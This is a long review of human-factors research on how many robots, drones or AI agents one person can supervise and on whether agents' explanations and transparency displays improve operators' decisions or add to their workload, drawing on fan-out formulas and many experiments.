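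A more direct way to find the limit is to keep adding robots until the team stops doing better. When Olsen and Wood gave people simulated robots for a search task, the benefit levelled off at about eight. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which describes that work, found other tasks in which the benefit didn't level off. Cummings and Mitchell report a similar spread in earlier simulations, where one operator controlled anywhere from 1 to 12 drones or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. These numbers depend on the job and the software, so none of them is a general human limit.

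### Agents that wait for attention

The fan-out formula assumes that each agent gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added two delays. An agent may have to queue while the person deals with another one, or it may wait because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. Both go into the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the agents in the example wait 15 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from five to three (60 / (15 + 15) + 1). The longer explanation lowers it to 2.5 (60 / (25 + 15) + 1), or two whole agents.

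To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had 7 events that called for a change of plan, and the other had 13. Each person used one of four versions of the planning software, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

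The largest delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. This averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 for the interaction itself. The lapses ranged from forgetting to release a circling drone to letting one fly into a danger zone. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays from the busier session into the formula, the predicted number of drones fell by 36 percent with the system that acted by itself and by up to 67 percent with the other software.

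The software's help sometimes made the problem worse. One version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the session. An explanation that encourages close study could similarly distract users from problems elsewhere, on top of the time it takes to read.

Only three people used each version of the software, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment did not show what the delays would be with two or eight. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, and the actual number could be lower still.

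Recent work suggests that both formulas are too optimistic. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, including Goodrich, argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage by itself with how long the person thinks it can. The first sets the maximum fan-out, and the further the person's estimate is from the truth, the further the actual fan-out falls below that maximum. In their study, the new model predicted people's performance better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different task.

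Explanations can therefore affect the number of agents in a second way. If a drone can manage alone for 60 seconds, someone who thinks it can manage for only 30 will visit it twice as often as necessary, and someone who thinks it can manage for two minutes will leave it stuck for one of them. A short message such as "no input needed for 60 seconds" could correct both mistakes. A full account of why the drone turned would take longer to read and might not improve the person's estimate.

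### Experiments that vary the number of agents

Monitoring two agents can be harder than monitoring one, even when the amount of work stays the same. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students worked with two kinds of agent. One recommended which uncrewed vehicle to send on a search, and the students had to check its advice against newer information. The other kept a ship on a set path, and the students had to decide from four readings whether to leave it alone, watch it or take over. They did eight tasks of each kind in every condition, monitoring either one agent at a time or two together.

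With two agents, average workload on the NASA questionnaire rose from 39.8 to 48.3. The students' ratings of their own situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6, and they reported more trouble keeping track of what the agents were doing. Awareness was lowest when the two agents were of different kinds. A time ratio based only on how long each task takes on its own would miss this extra load, because the tasks were the same. The load presumably came from dividing attention and switching between agents, so a realistic estimate of the time required has to include both. The ratings reflect how the students felt, and the researchers didn't report whether their decisions got worse in this experiment.

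*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The studies mainly examined what happened when the number of drones changed from one clip to the next.

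Changes of two to four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, but they affected how hard the task felt. People tended to rate a given number of drones as harder after watching a slightly larger group, and as easier after watching a slightly smaller one. With jumps of eight drones, this difference in ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease.

Hunt and colleagues conclude that some workload lingers after a small reduction, and that a large change resets it. The patterns are modest and the groups were small. If the patterns hold up, workload depends partly on what the person was doing a moment earlier, which a ratio calculated for the present moment leaves out. An operator's sense of strain also seems to be a poor guide to accuracy, since each could change without the other. However, the task involved no decisions or messages. Hunt and colleagues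 note that software could do most of this kind of watching, and operators would then spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

In November 2021, one person at a time commanded about a hundred vehicles at a US Army training site, far more than any of these formulas seem to allow. The trial was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme on swarms run by the US military research agency DARPA. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that a single human can. On the main days of data collection, the commander had 81 to 93 physical drones and ground robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The mission was to search a mock town for information, avoid or disable hostile devices, and find and secure a target.

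The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and gave most orders to groups, such as an order to survey a certain building. Software then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones, and disabled vehicles went back for repair without an order. The team had also prepared mission plans, so the commander could start a whole phase with one signal. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024), Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play and adjusting it slightly.

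Grouping lets one person manage more vehicles than the simple prediction suggests, because the formula counts whatever needs separate attention, which can be a whole group. If each group needs 15 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone, one person can manage five groups, or 100 vehicles at 20 per group. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* explains that fan-out applies to independent robots, where a person's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. Effort grows faster when robots have to coordinate closely and the person does the coordinating. In OFFSET, software did much of the coordinating, so extra vehicles added much less to the commander's load.

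Some systems don't even require the user to choose groups. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes software that its developers took to an earlier OFFSET exercise. The user marks the most important areas on a tablet, and the vehicles communicate with each other to divide their time among those areas. The user doesn't have to track each vehicle, though the developers had not yet tested how much mental effort this saves.

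The 2021 trial found little overload, but its measurements could have missed some. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these readings to estimate overall workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent counted as overload, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload with an average from a model of another task, which can't show when the commander had too much to look at. The algorithm also worked from 30-second stretches of data, long enough to smooth out an overload lasting ten or twelve seconds.

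The trial had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and worked on it since 2017. They shared command of the largest deployment, which had 140 physical and 60 simulated vehicles, and the team recorded no workload data for it. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and passed on radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work into five roles, with one person planning the mission, another operating the swarm and a third looking after the condition of the vehicles. So "one person" in these trials means one person giving the orders while others do the supporting work.

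The measures also covered workload, stress and fatigue, but not whether commanders knew why a particular vehicle had done something. They may not have needed to know. But a person who has to find out why one drone left its group needs information that the group display leaves out. In experiments, Perkins (2025, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*) found that controlling agents in groups allowed larger teams but reduced people's ability to see what individual agents were doing and to direct them.

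Grouping explanations saves time when the agents act for the same reason. If fog turns back 20 drones, one 60-word message can explain all of them and takes 15 seconds to read. If each drone turns back for a different reason, 20 messages of that length come to 1,200 words and take five minutes. A group message that mentions only the fog would mislead the reader if one drone had turned back because of a failing motor.

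### How long does an exchange with an AI agent take?

People who work with AI agents on software or office tasks usually have more than twelve seconds, but they also have to give instructions, answer questions and check results. In *Leverage Laws*, Stan Loosmore proposes a formula for the time that one such exchange takes:

t = α × I / ρ_in + (1 − α) × I / ρ_out

I is the useful information exchanged, in bits, and α is the share of it that goes from the person to the agent. Information moves from person to agent at rate ρ_in and from agent to person at rate ρ_out. Suppose the agent sends the 60-word explanation, which is 300 bits at one bit per letter. The person reads it at 20 bits per second, then speaks a 12-word reply, or 60 bits, at the same rate. Reading takes 15 seconds and speaking takes 3, for a total of 18 seconds. A faster microphone or better dictation software could save at most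 the 3 seconds of speaking.

The framework then multiplies the time by a factor for the overhead of each kind of exchange: planning the task, handling interruptions and reviewing the result. If refocusing after an interruption adds half as much time again, the factor is 1.5 and the 18 seconds become 27. Loosmore assumes that every task requires the person and the agent to exchange a minimum amount of information, so someone who gives brief instructions answers more questions later or spends longer on the review.

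Most of these terms have not been measured. The two rates have only rough limits. Nobody has measured the cost factors, and α is known only as a rough ordering, with planning expected to involve more input from the person than review does. It is also unclear how to decide which bits are useful, how much of a task is new to the agent, and how quickly a shared history speeds up communication. The formula can show which part of an exchange is worth shortening, but it can't yet predict how many minutes a real review will take.

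It also doesn't include a deadline. To find out whether a person can keep up, one would have to divide the exchange time by the time available, or use that exchange time as the interaction time in the fan-out formula. If an agent works alone for 60 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention, one person could in principle keep five such agents going. *Leverage Laws* suggests instead that short runs let a person overlap tasks, while long runs force them to work on tasks one after another. That makes sense if each task needs the result of the previous one. For independent tasks, the fan-out formula implies the opposite, because a long run gives the person more time to deal with other agents.

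Loosmore proposes an experiment to test the split between the two directions. The same people would do matched tasks, once with a faster way to give instructions, such as voice input, and once with a denser display of the agent's work. The framework predicts that voice input will save more time in planning and the display more in review. If both save about the same proportion in every phase, the split is wrong.

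## Does showing more of an agent's reasoning help or overload people?

When experiments varied how much of its reasoning an agent showed, people usually decided as well or better with the fuller display, and didn't report a heavier workload. Based on the time ratio, the extra reading should have left them more rushed, but most of the experiments didn't find this. In some, though, people took longer, felt overloaded or gained nothing, and reviewers of this research disagree about how much good transparency does.

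### Three reviews

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 studies of safety-critical work, such as supervising drones or running a nuclear plant, selected from 1,714 search results. Participants judged an agent's proposals in six studies, supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary in five, and only watched an agent in the other six.

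The results were clearest for people who judged an agent's proposals. Several studies found that they accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones when they could see the agent's reasons, and no study found that their decisions got worse. Their workload didn't change. One study found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. For people who only watched an agent, the benefit was unclear, partly because most of these studies gave them no task they could do well or badly.

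Only two of the 17 studies found that workload rose. In one, people supervised a simple robot that reported what it saw and did. Some versions also gave reasons, such as "in order to avoid a collision". The extra words raised workload scores mainly on the scale for physical demand, perhaps because participants counted reading as physical work. The other study inferred higher workload from longer eye fixations, which can have other causes.

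Van de Merwe and colleagues compared the results study by study because many studies reported too few statistics to calculate an average effect. The studies had 10 to 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used students or other people without experience of the job. A small experiment can easily miss a moderate rise in workload, so many findings of "no effect" are weaker evidence than they look.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) did average results, across 81 studies, and their findings were more favourable. Short (2026) reports in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* that they found transparency reduced errors, with an effect size of 0.99, and increased trust (0.81). It also increased dependence, meaning how often people go along with the automation (0.45). Such effect sizes usually express a difference in standard deviations, and by convention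 0.8 counts as large. However, transparency seems to have reduced errors least when people most needed to notice a mistake. When the automation failed, errors fell much less than in routine work (0.44 compared with 1.02), while dependence rose more (0.92 compared with 0.22).

The review least favourable to transparency is Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023). She found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured how well people did the task, but worried that pooling them all would mean comparing "apples to bananas". One of her analyses therefore included only comparisons in which one display gave a single type of information that the other left out, which left ten studies. She writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that we can't conclude from these ten that transparency improves performance on average.

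These results conflict less than they seem. In the 81 studies, almost anything counted as transparency, including explanations of how a system works, confidence ratings and raw data, and many studies added several things at once. People who get reasons, predictions and graphs in addition to a bare recommendation may benefit a lot, even if each addition alone helps too little for ten studies to detect. Rajabiyazdi also assumed that the true effect differs between systems. If it does, the average over ten studies is uncertain and a poor guide to the effect in a new system. She had not yet checked for publication bias, which could make transparency look better than it is if journals prefer studies that find a benefit.

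Her analysis undercuts the general rule that showing more is better, though it doesn't show that transparency is useless. Her own experiment also undercuts the rule. In it, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. A machine learning program gave its assessment with a graph of the sensor readings that had counted most, the decision rules it had followed, or both. She found no evidence that showing these reasons improved the students' performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the program.

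### Choosing between an agent's plans

In two of the best-known experiments in favour of transparency, participants defended a base with uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. An agent proposed plans, and participants had to choose the best one. The first experiment was reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), and the follow-up in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020). In the first, the sparsest display showed only the basic plan, a fuller one added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also showed its predictions and what it was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

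In both experiments, people made more correct choices with the more transparent displays, and their workload didn't rise. Mercado's participants took about the same time with each display. Stowers and colleagues' participants probably took longer with the fullest display, though later papers contradict each other about this.

A series of Australian experiments found that people can also decide faster when they see more of an agent's reasoning. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 short missions, with up to 25 seconds in each to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, weight each factor as the mission specified, and adjust the figures for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was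 right three times out of four.

In half the missions, the students saw how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. In the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, and bar graphs of its adjusted figures, with symbols for the conditions it had taken into account.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
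| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Since three-quarters of the advice was right, these figures work out to about 82 percent correct decisions with low transparency and 86 percent with high. In practice missions without the Recommender, the students had chosen correctly about 83 percent of the time, in about 14 seconds. The low-transparency advice therefore made them faster but no more accurate than they had been alone. They became more accurate only when the program showed its reasoning, and even that gain may partly reflect practice, since they did the unaided missions first.

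The improvement came almost entirely from students accepting good advice more often. When the Recommender overlooked a condition, the bar graph lacked a symbol, which a careful reader could have noticed by comparing the graph with the map. Yet the students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice with either display. The graphs seem to have reassured students about correct advice more than they helped them spot mistakes.

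About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This did not improve their decisions overall. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice. The time saved by high transparency also shrank in this group, from 1.25 seconds to 0.74, and was no longer statistically significant.

Other experiments with the same kind of task agree with most of these findings. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, also found that a fuller display sped up correct decisions and lowered workload. They attribute this to their icons and graphs, since most earlier studies had presented the extra information as text. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, higher transparency again improved accuracy and speed and lowered workload.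 A message telling people with misplaced trust to take their time and check the display gave no further benefit.

A 25-second limit is generous for a decision that takes about 11 seconds. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people with only 12 seconds were less accurate and reported more workload, and high transparency didn't prevent this.

### When one more detail makes things worse

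Wright and colleagues' experiments with the convoy agent RoboLeader show that a fuller explanation can lead to worse decisions than a shorter one. In the first experiment, participants knew little about their surroundings beyond what the agent told them. Those who saw the reason for a suggested detour accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. When the agent also showed how old its information was, participants again accepted more wrong suggestions.

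In the second experiment, participants had more information about the surroundings to check the agent against. Seeing the agent's reasons lowered their mental demand and made them more satisfied with their own performance, but it didn't improve their awareness, their trust or their work on the other tasks. Also showing how old the information was encouraged complacency in this experiment too.

Lack of time can't explain this, because the decisions had no deadline. The age of a report is hard to use. An hour-old report of an ambush might mean that the danger has passed or that nobody has looked since, and the agent didn't specify which. Some participants may have left the decision to the agent because they couldn't interpret the report's age.

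### Awareness that takes longer

People with experience of the job also need more time when an agent shows its reasons. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 ship navigators interpreted the displays of a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much the displays showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input.

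Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Complex traffic also slowed them down at every level of transparency. It normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand too, but the fuller displays offset this effect.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's thesis, reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then refined the display designs in workshops with five. So inexperienced users or a careless layout probably didn't cause the delay. Whether the delay matters depends on how much time the navigator has. On the open sea, a navigator may have minutes to spare, but in a crowded strait a few extra seconds could use up all the time available. The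 researchers warn developers to be careful when applying transparency to time-critical work.

More detail can also slow each decision but reduce the number of decisions. In a simulated search for a lost person, 25 students sent out four search teams per round, for up to five rounds. The instructions were to find the person in as few rounds as possible and to work fast, but no clock cut a round short. A computer model predicted where the person might have gone, and its predictions came in four levels of detail:

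- four rings around the starting point, with a 25, 50, 75 or 95 percent chance that the person was inside
- a map of the search areas, each shaded by the chance of finding the person there
- a heat map, which also showed variation within each area
- the raw paths that the model had simulated, drawn as lines

Students typically found the person in three rounds with the simulated paths, but more than half had not found the person after all five rounds with the rings. Each round took about 37 percent longer with the paths, so three rounds took about as long as four with the rings. By these typical figures, students using the most detailed display took longer over each decision but finished the search sooner. However, with only 25 students, the difference in the number of rounds was not quite statistically significant.

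The rings contained the least information, but students rated them as the most work. They found the shaded map easiest, and the difference between these two was significant. The map showed each area where they could send a team in a single shade, while with the rings they had to work out which areas overlapped with which probabilities. More detail can apparently reduce effort when its form matches the decision.

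### Drones that report aloud

The clearest case of overload comes from an experiment in which the agents talked. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) studied how much information simulated crew members should give to instructors on US Navy patrol aircraft. They turned the job into a fishing game in which each player worked with five drones. Three drones reported on the fish without being asked, and the other two waited for spoken commands. After two practice rounds, players completed five timed missions to catch certain fish.

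Each of the 45 participants played with drones at one of three levels of transparency. If a drone couldn't drop its line, a player at the lowest level heard only "Error". At the middle level, the player also heard that the problem was with deployment, and at the highest level, the player also heard that the drone had run out of spotted bait.

Players at the highest level reported significantly more workload than those at the lowest, mainly because they felt more mental demand and time pressure. They didn't catch more of the right fish or answer more questions about the situation correctly. Bond and colleagues suggest that the long reports kept players listening and made them wait for a gap before giving a command. A screen would have let them skip what they didn't need.

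The detail did have some use. Players at the two higher levels used less bait and fewer hooks than those at the lowest, and players at the highest level caught no wrong fish. These differences come from small extra comparisons, so they are only suggestive. Letting players write their own voice commands, a change unrelated to transparency, helped more. Those players had an average fishing score of 0.57, compared with 0.39 for players who had to learn a fixed set.

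The experiment had about 15 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest gain in awareness or performance. It also included no real experts, and hardly anyone caught all the fish. Some players may have been too busy with the basic task for any version of the reports to help them.

### Reasons that add nothing to the advice

Even without time pressure, people may not make better decisions when they see the data behind a recommendation. In two online experiments by Short, students decided whether a school should close because of snow, following a rule to close it if six inches or more fell. A fictional forecaster predicted the next day's snowfall, and its forecasts pointed to the right decision either 70 or 90 percent of the time. Each student made 20 decisions, apparently without a time limit. For half of the decisions, students also saw the data behind the forecast: temperature,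 humidity, air pressure, and whether the wind would carry the storm to the school.

In the first experiment, with 202 students in the analysis, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. Students who saw the data made fewer correct decisions. In the second experiment, with 161 students, the data matched the snow that actually fell, so they could reveal a bad forecast. Students followed the forecast less often when they saw the data, but they were no more accurate, apparently because they had become more sceptical without learning which forecasts to doubt.

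One reason may be that nobody told them how to turn the four indicators into inches of snow, and several said the display was confusing. Some of the drop in accuracy in the first experiment may also have come from harder questions. Each condition used its own fixed list of forecasts, and students did worse on forecasts near six inches. At 70 percent reliability, the list with data had more of these forecasts than the list without.

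About 80 percent of the students in each experiment said only good things about the extra data, and most thought the forecasts with data were more accurate, though both kinds were equally reliable. People's preference for an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it helps them.

### Does the information replace a search?

These conflicting results may have the same explanation as the fuel figure for drone 3: added information saves time only when it replaces a search or calculation the person would otherwise have made. Suppose a figure takes r seconds to read. Without it, the person would have worked it out on a share p of occasions, taking s seconds each time. On average, showing the figure saves time if:

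p × s > r

If the supervisor of the six drones needs 2 seconds to read a fuel figure and 15 seconds to work it out, displaying the figure saves time on average when the supervisor would otherwise have worked it out on more than 13 percent of occasions. A supervisor with only 12 seconds to decide can't finish the calculation, so the same figure may then add reading time without saving any.

The experiments fit this explanation to different degrees:

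| Experiment | What people would probably have done without the information | What happened with it | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues, vehicle choice | Calculated the figures for both vehicles | Faster decisions, lower workload | Good |
| Search for a lost person | Guessed where to look, over more rounds | Longer rounds, but fewer of them | Good |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, ship navigators | Judged the planned manoeuvre without reconstructing the system's reasoning | Better awareness, slower comprehension | Good |
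| Bond and colleagues, fishing drones | Guessed the cause of an error, but done without most other details | Higher workload, fewer supplies used | Partial |
| Stowers and colleagues, base defence | Compared the plans themselves | Probably slower decisions | Poor |
| Wright and colleagues, first convoy experiment | Decided on what little they knew | No difference in time | Poor |

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct support, because it measured how often people checked an automated recommendation. With more transparency, people checked less often and decided faster, as one would expect if the display made some of the checking unnecessary.

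In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants steered simulated ships clear of collisions with the help of an imperfect aid. Explaining beforehand what the aid took into account made them follow its advice more and perform better, and reading the explanation took no time from the task. Estimates of the aid's confidence, shown next to each piece of advice during the task, brought no benefit.

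In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. In the first two experiments, the screens showed the automation's activity beside the components it controlled, among other additions. Operators using these screens responded faster to disturbances and found the task less complex.

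In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant by itself, and two separate displays showed what it was doing and had already done. Without the displays, operators had to infer this from the plant's readings. Workload and awareness were the same with the displays, even though they should have saved effort, and operators noticed fewer irregularities in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra displays drew the operators' attention away and that watching both the agent and the plant was too much. The operators still had to watch the plant, and giving people information saves them a search only if they no longer need to make it, or at least believe they don't.

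The result from Stowers and colleagues is harder to explain. Their participants had to compare plans anyway, so predictions about each plan should have saved them time. The format may have slowed them, since they read about the uncertainty in text, whereas the students in the faster experiments saw graphs. In the formula, text would raise r, the time needed to read. But this explanation is hard to disprove if any slow result can be attributed to a slow format. To test it, researchers would have to record what people look up or calculate with the sparse display, then use that to predict who will save time with the fuller one.

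The formula also covers only time, so it can't explain why participants in Wright and colleagues' study made worse decisions when they learned the age of a report, or why the data behind a snow forecast didn't help people. In both cases, people had enough time but couldn't tell what the information meant for their decision.

Saving time doesn't show that the skipped checks were unnecessary, since some of them would have caught a mistake. The students Tatasciore and colleagues tested were no worse at catching wrong advice when they decided faster, but Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with uncrewed vehicles, by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which people rejected less of the wrong advice when transparency was higher. A clear graph of the fuel left on return could save drone 3's supervisor a calculation. But if the software left out the wind, the graph will look just as clear,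 and a supervisor who no longer does the calculation loses a chance to notice the error.

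## What do explanations do when the task keeps moving?

In a dynamic task, the situation keeps changing while a person reads, thinks or decides, so an explanation may be out of date before they finish reading it. They may also miss something else while they read. If a supervisor of six drones spends ten seconds reading about one, nobody watches the other five during that time. Some of the experiments that favour transparency don't account for this lost monitoring time. Wright and colleagues, for example, paused their simulation during each decision.

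In several dynamic experiments, people trusted or understood an agent better when it explained itself, but they worked no faster or more accurately. The effects of explanations on trust, understanding and performance therefore need to be considered separately. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a dynamic simulator on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference.

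### Text and speech in a kitchen game

*Overcooked* is a video game about cooking in a cramped kitchen, and researchers use a simplified version to test how well agents work with people. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 38 people make onion soup with an agent in four sessions of 80 seconds. The two cooks had to fetch onions, fill a pot, find a dish and serve the soup. A counter filled the middle of the kitchen, so they often blocked each other. Players therefore had to watch the pot, the agent and their own route at once, and the game never paused.

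The agent chose one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion, ten times a second. When eight graduate students saw all these choices in a pilot test, they couldn't follow them or respond to them. Fernandes and Sardinha then limited the messages to moments that affected the other player, such as when the two cooks were about to collide or the agent switched to a new subtask. They also left at least six seconds between messages, which allowed about 13 per session. A typical message gave the agent's next subtask.

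Fourteen players saw these messages as text at the bottom of the screen, ten heard them in a synthetic voice, and fourteen received none. Players without messages scored 125 on average and those with messages 114, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The text and speech groups had almost the same scores (113 and 116) and ratings of mental demand.

Players with messages seemed to improve faster, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6, though this difference was also not statistically significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent. But if the average scores cover all four sessions, then at these rates players with messages would have gone from about 100 points to 128, and the others from 118 to 132. Players with messages may then have improved faster partly because they lost points at first, while they got used to the messages.

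Some players in the text group didn't notice the messages until a late session because they were looking at the middle of the screen. Nobody who heard the messages reported this problem, but those players rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no messages. Fernandes and Sardinha think that a voice leads people to expect a partner who does what it says. This agent couldn't do that, since it reconsidered its subtask every tenth of a second. One player in the text group noticed that it kept announcing one thing and then doing another.

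The result about the bond needs replicating, because it rests on ten people who heard the voice. A shorter conference version by Fernandes and Sardinha reports no significant effect on any of these ratings. But better wording can't fix the problem behind the broken announcements. If an agent may change its plan within a second, a message about the plan can be wrong before the person has finished reading it. The agent would have to commit to a plan for a few seconds, or say how likely the plan is to change.

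Speech did not overload these players, whereas long reports from drones overloaded players in Bond and colleagues' fishing game. In this game, only one agent spoke, and it said at most one short phrase every six seconds. This suggests that the amount of speech matters more than the use of speech itself, though the games differed in many other ways.

Speech and images can also complement each other. *ATCion* (2026) tested a system that shows pilots icons in the cockpit alongside spoken instructions from air traffic control. Pilots using the system misunderstood fewer instructions and reported the lowest average workload, and they flew as well and replied as quickly as without it. The icons helped most with long instructions, which are hard to remember once the voice has stopped. These instructions came from human controllers, but an agent's spoken explanation disappears just as quickly.

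However, presenting information through a different sense doesn't necessarily free up attention. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched for hazards around ground and air vehicles while receiving information through different senses, including touch. The choice of senses affected their situation awareness but not their overall workload. Monitoring aircraft was harder than monitoring ground vehicles, mainly because the situation was more demanding and people understood less of it.

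### Do novices and experts need the same explanation?

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) paired a person with a robot helper in the building game Minecraft. They had to finish a house made of 89 objects as fast as possible. The robot gathered materials, made some of the parts and left them in a shared chest, while the person did all the building and could also gather materials.

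The person's screen could show four things at once: their own view, the robot's view, the rules the robot used to guess what the person was doing, and the rules it used to choose its next action. The rules appeared either as a short phrase giving only the result or as a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that led to one of four results. The tree for the robot's own actions changed in five phases as the house went up, so people couldn't just learn it once.

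A first experiment tested how well people understood the robot when they had nothing else to do. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation and ten minutes with none. The game stopped every two minutes for questions. Both the phrase and the tree helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next.

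In the second experiment, 30 people had to build the house themselves, and the tree's advantage disappeared. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts because their times for building the house alone fell into two clusters. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They also built more slowly when the screen showed both sets of rules than when it showed only how the robot chose its own actions.

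A test of understanding can therefore favour an explanation that doesn't help people while they work. People who watched the game could study the tree as long as it was on screen, but builders who looked at it had to stop building or build with less attention. They also may not have needed its extra detail. To keep building, they mainly had to know which materials would soon be in the chest, and the phrase about the robot's current job was probably enough for that.

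For experts, even the phrase may have taken more time on average than it saved. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot, which they had designed to be cooperative, already behaved much as experts expected. In the earlier formula, this means there was only a small chance that an expert would otherwise have stopped to work out the robot's next action. Yet both novices and experts rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they saw the tree.

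The split between novices and experts calls for some caution because the groups were small and Paleja and colleagues formed them after finding the clusters in the data. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so the "novices" were really the slower players. Fast players may differ from slow ones in more than knowledge. For example, they miss out on more building for each second they spend reading.

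The kitchen game fits the pattern loosely. Its players rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10, and their scores were, if anything, lower with explanations. But knowing games is different from knowing a particular agent. An experienced pilot may understand the weather and still not know why new software suggests flying around it. The trained ship navigators in van de Merwe and colleagues' study, for example, still gained from a more transparent system.

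Experience also affects what people think of such systems. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* reports that, compared with experienced controllers, students expected AI to affect their work more and were more willing to use it.

### Explaining the easy part of a decision

In a radar task, people got no better at finding a hostile ship when a program explained its suspicions. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, showed each of 126 people a screen with their own ship and six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the person's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. The other five patrolled or headed for destinations. All six made about a quarter of their moves in random directions, which made the patterns harder to see.

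People had to steer their ship, watch how the others responded and remember earlier moves. They could stop at any point from move 5 to move 35 and name the hostile ship and its behaviour. In earlier studies, unaided people had succeeded about half the time. Here, a program highlighted its main suspect from the sixth move, and people succeeded in 75 percent of trials. They would have done better by always agreeing with the program, which was right 87 percent of the time.

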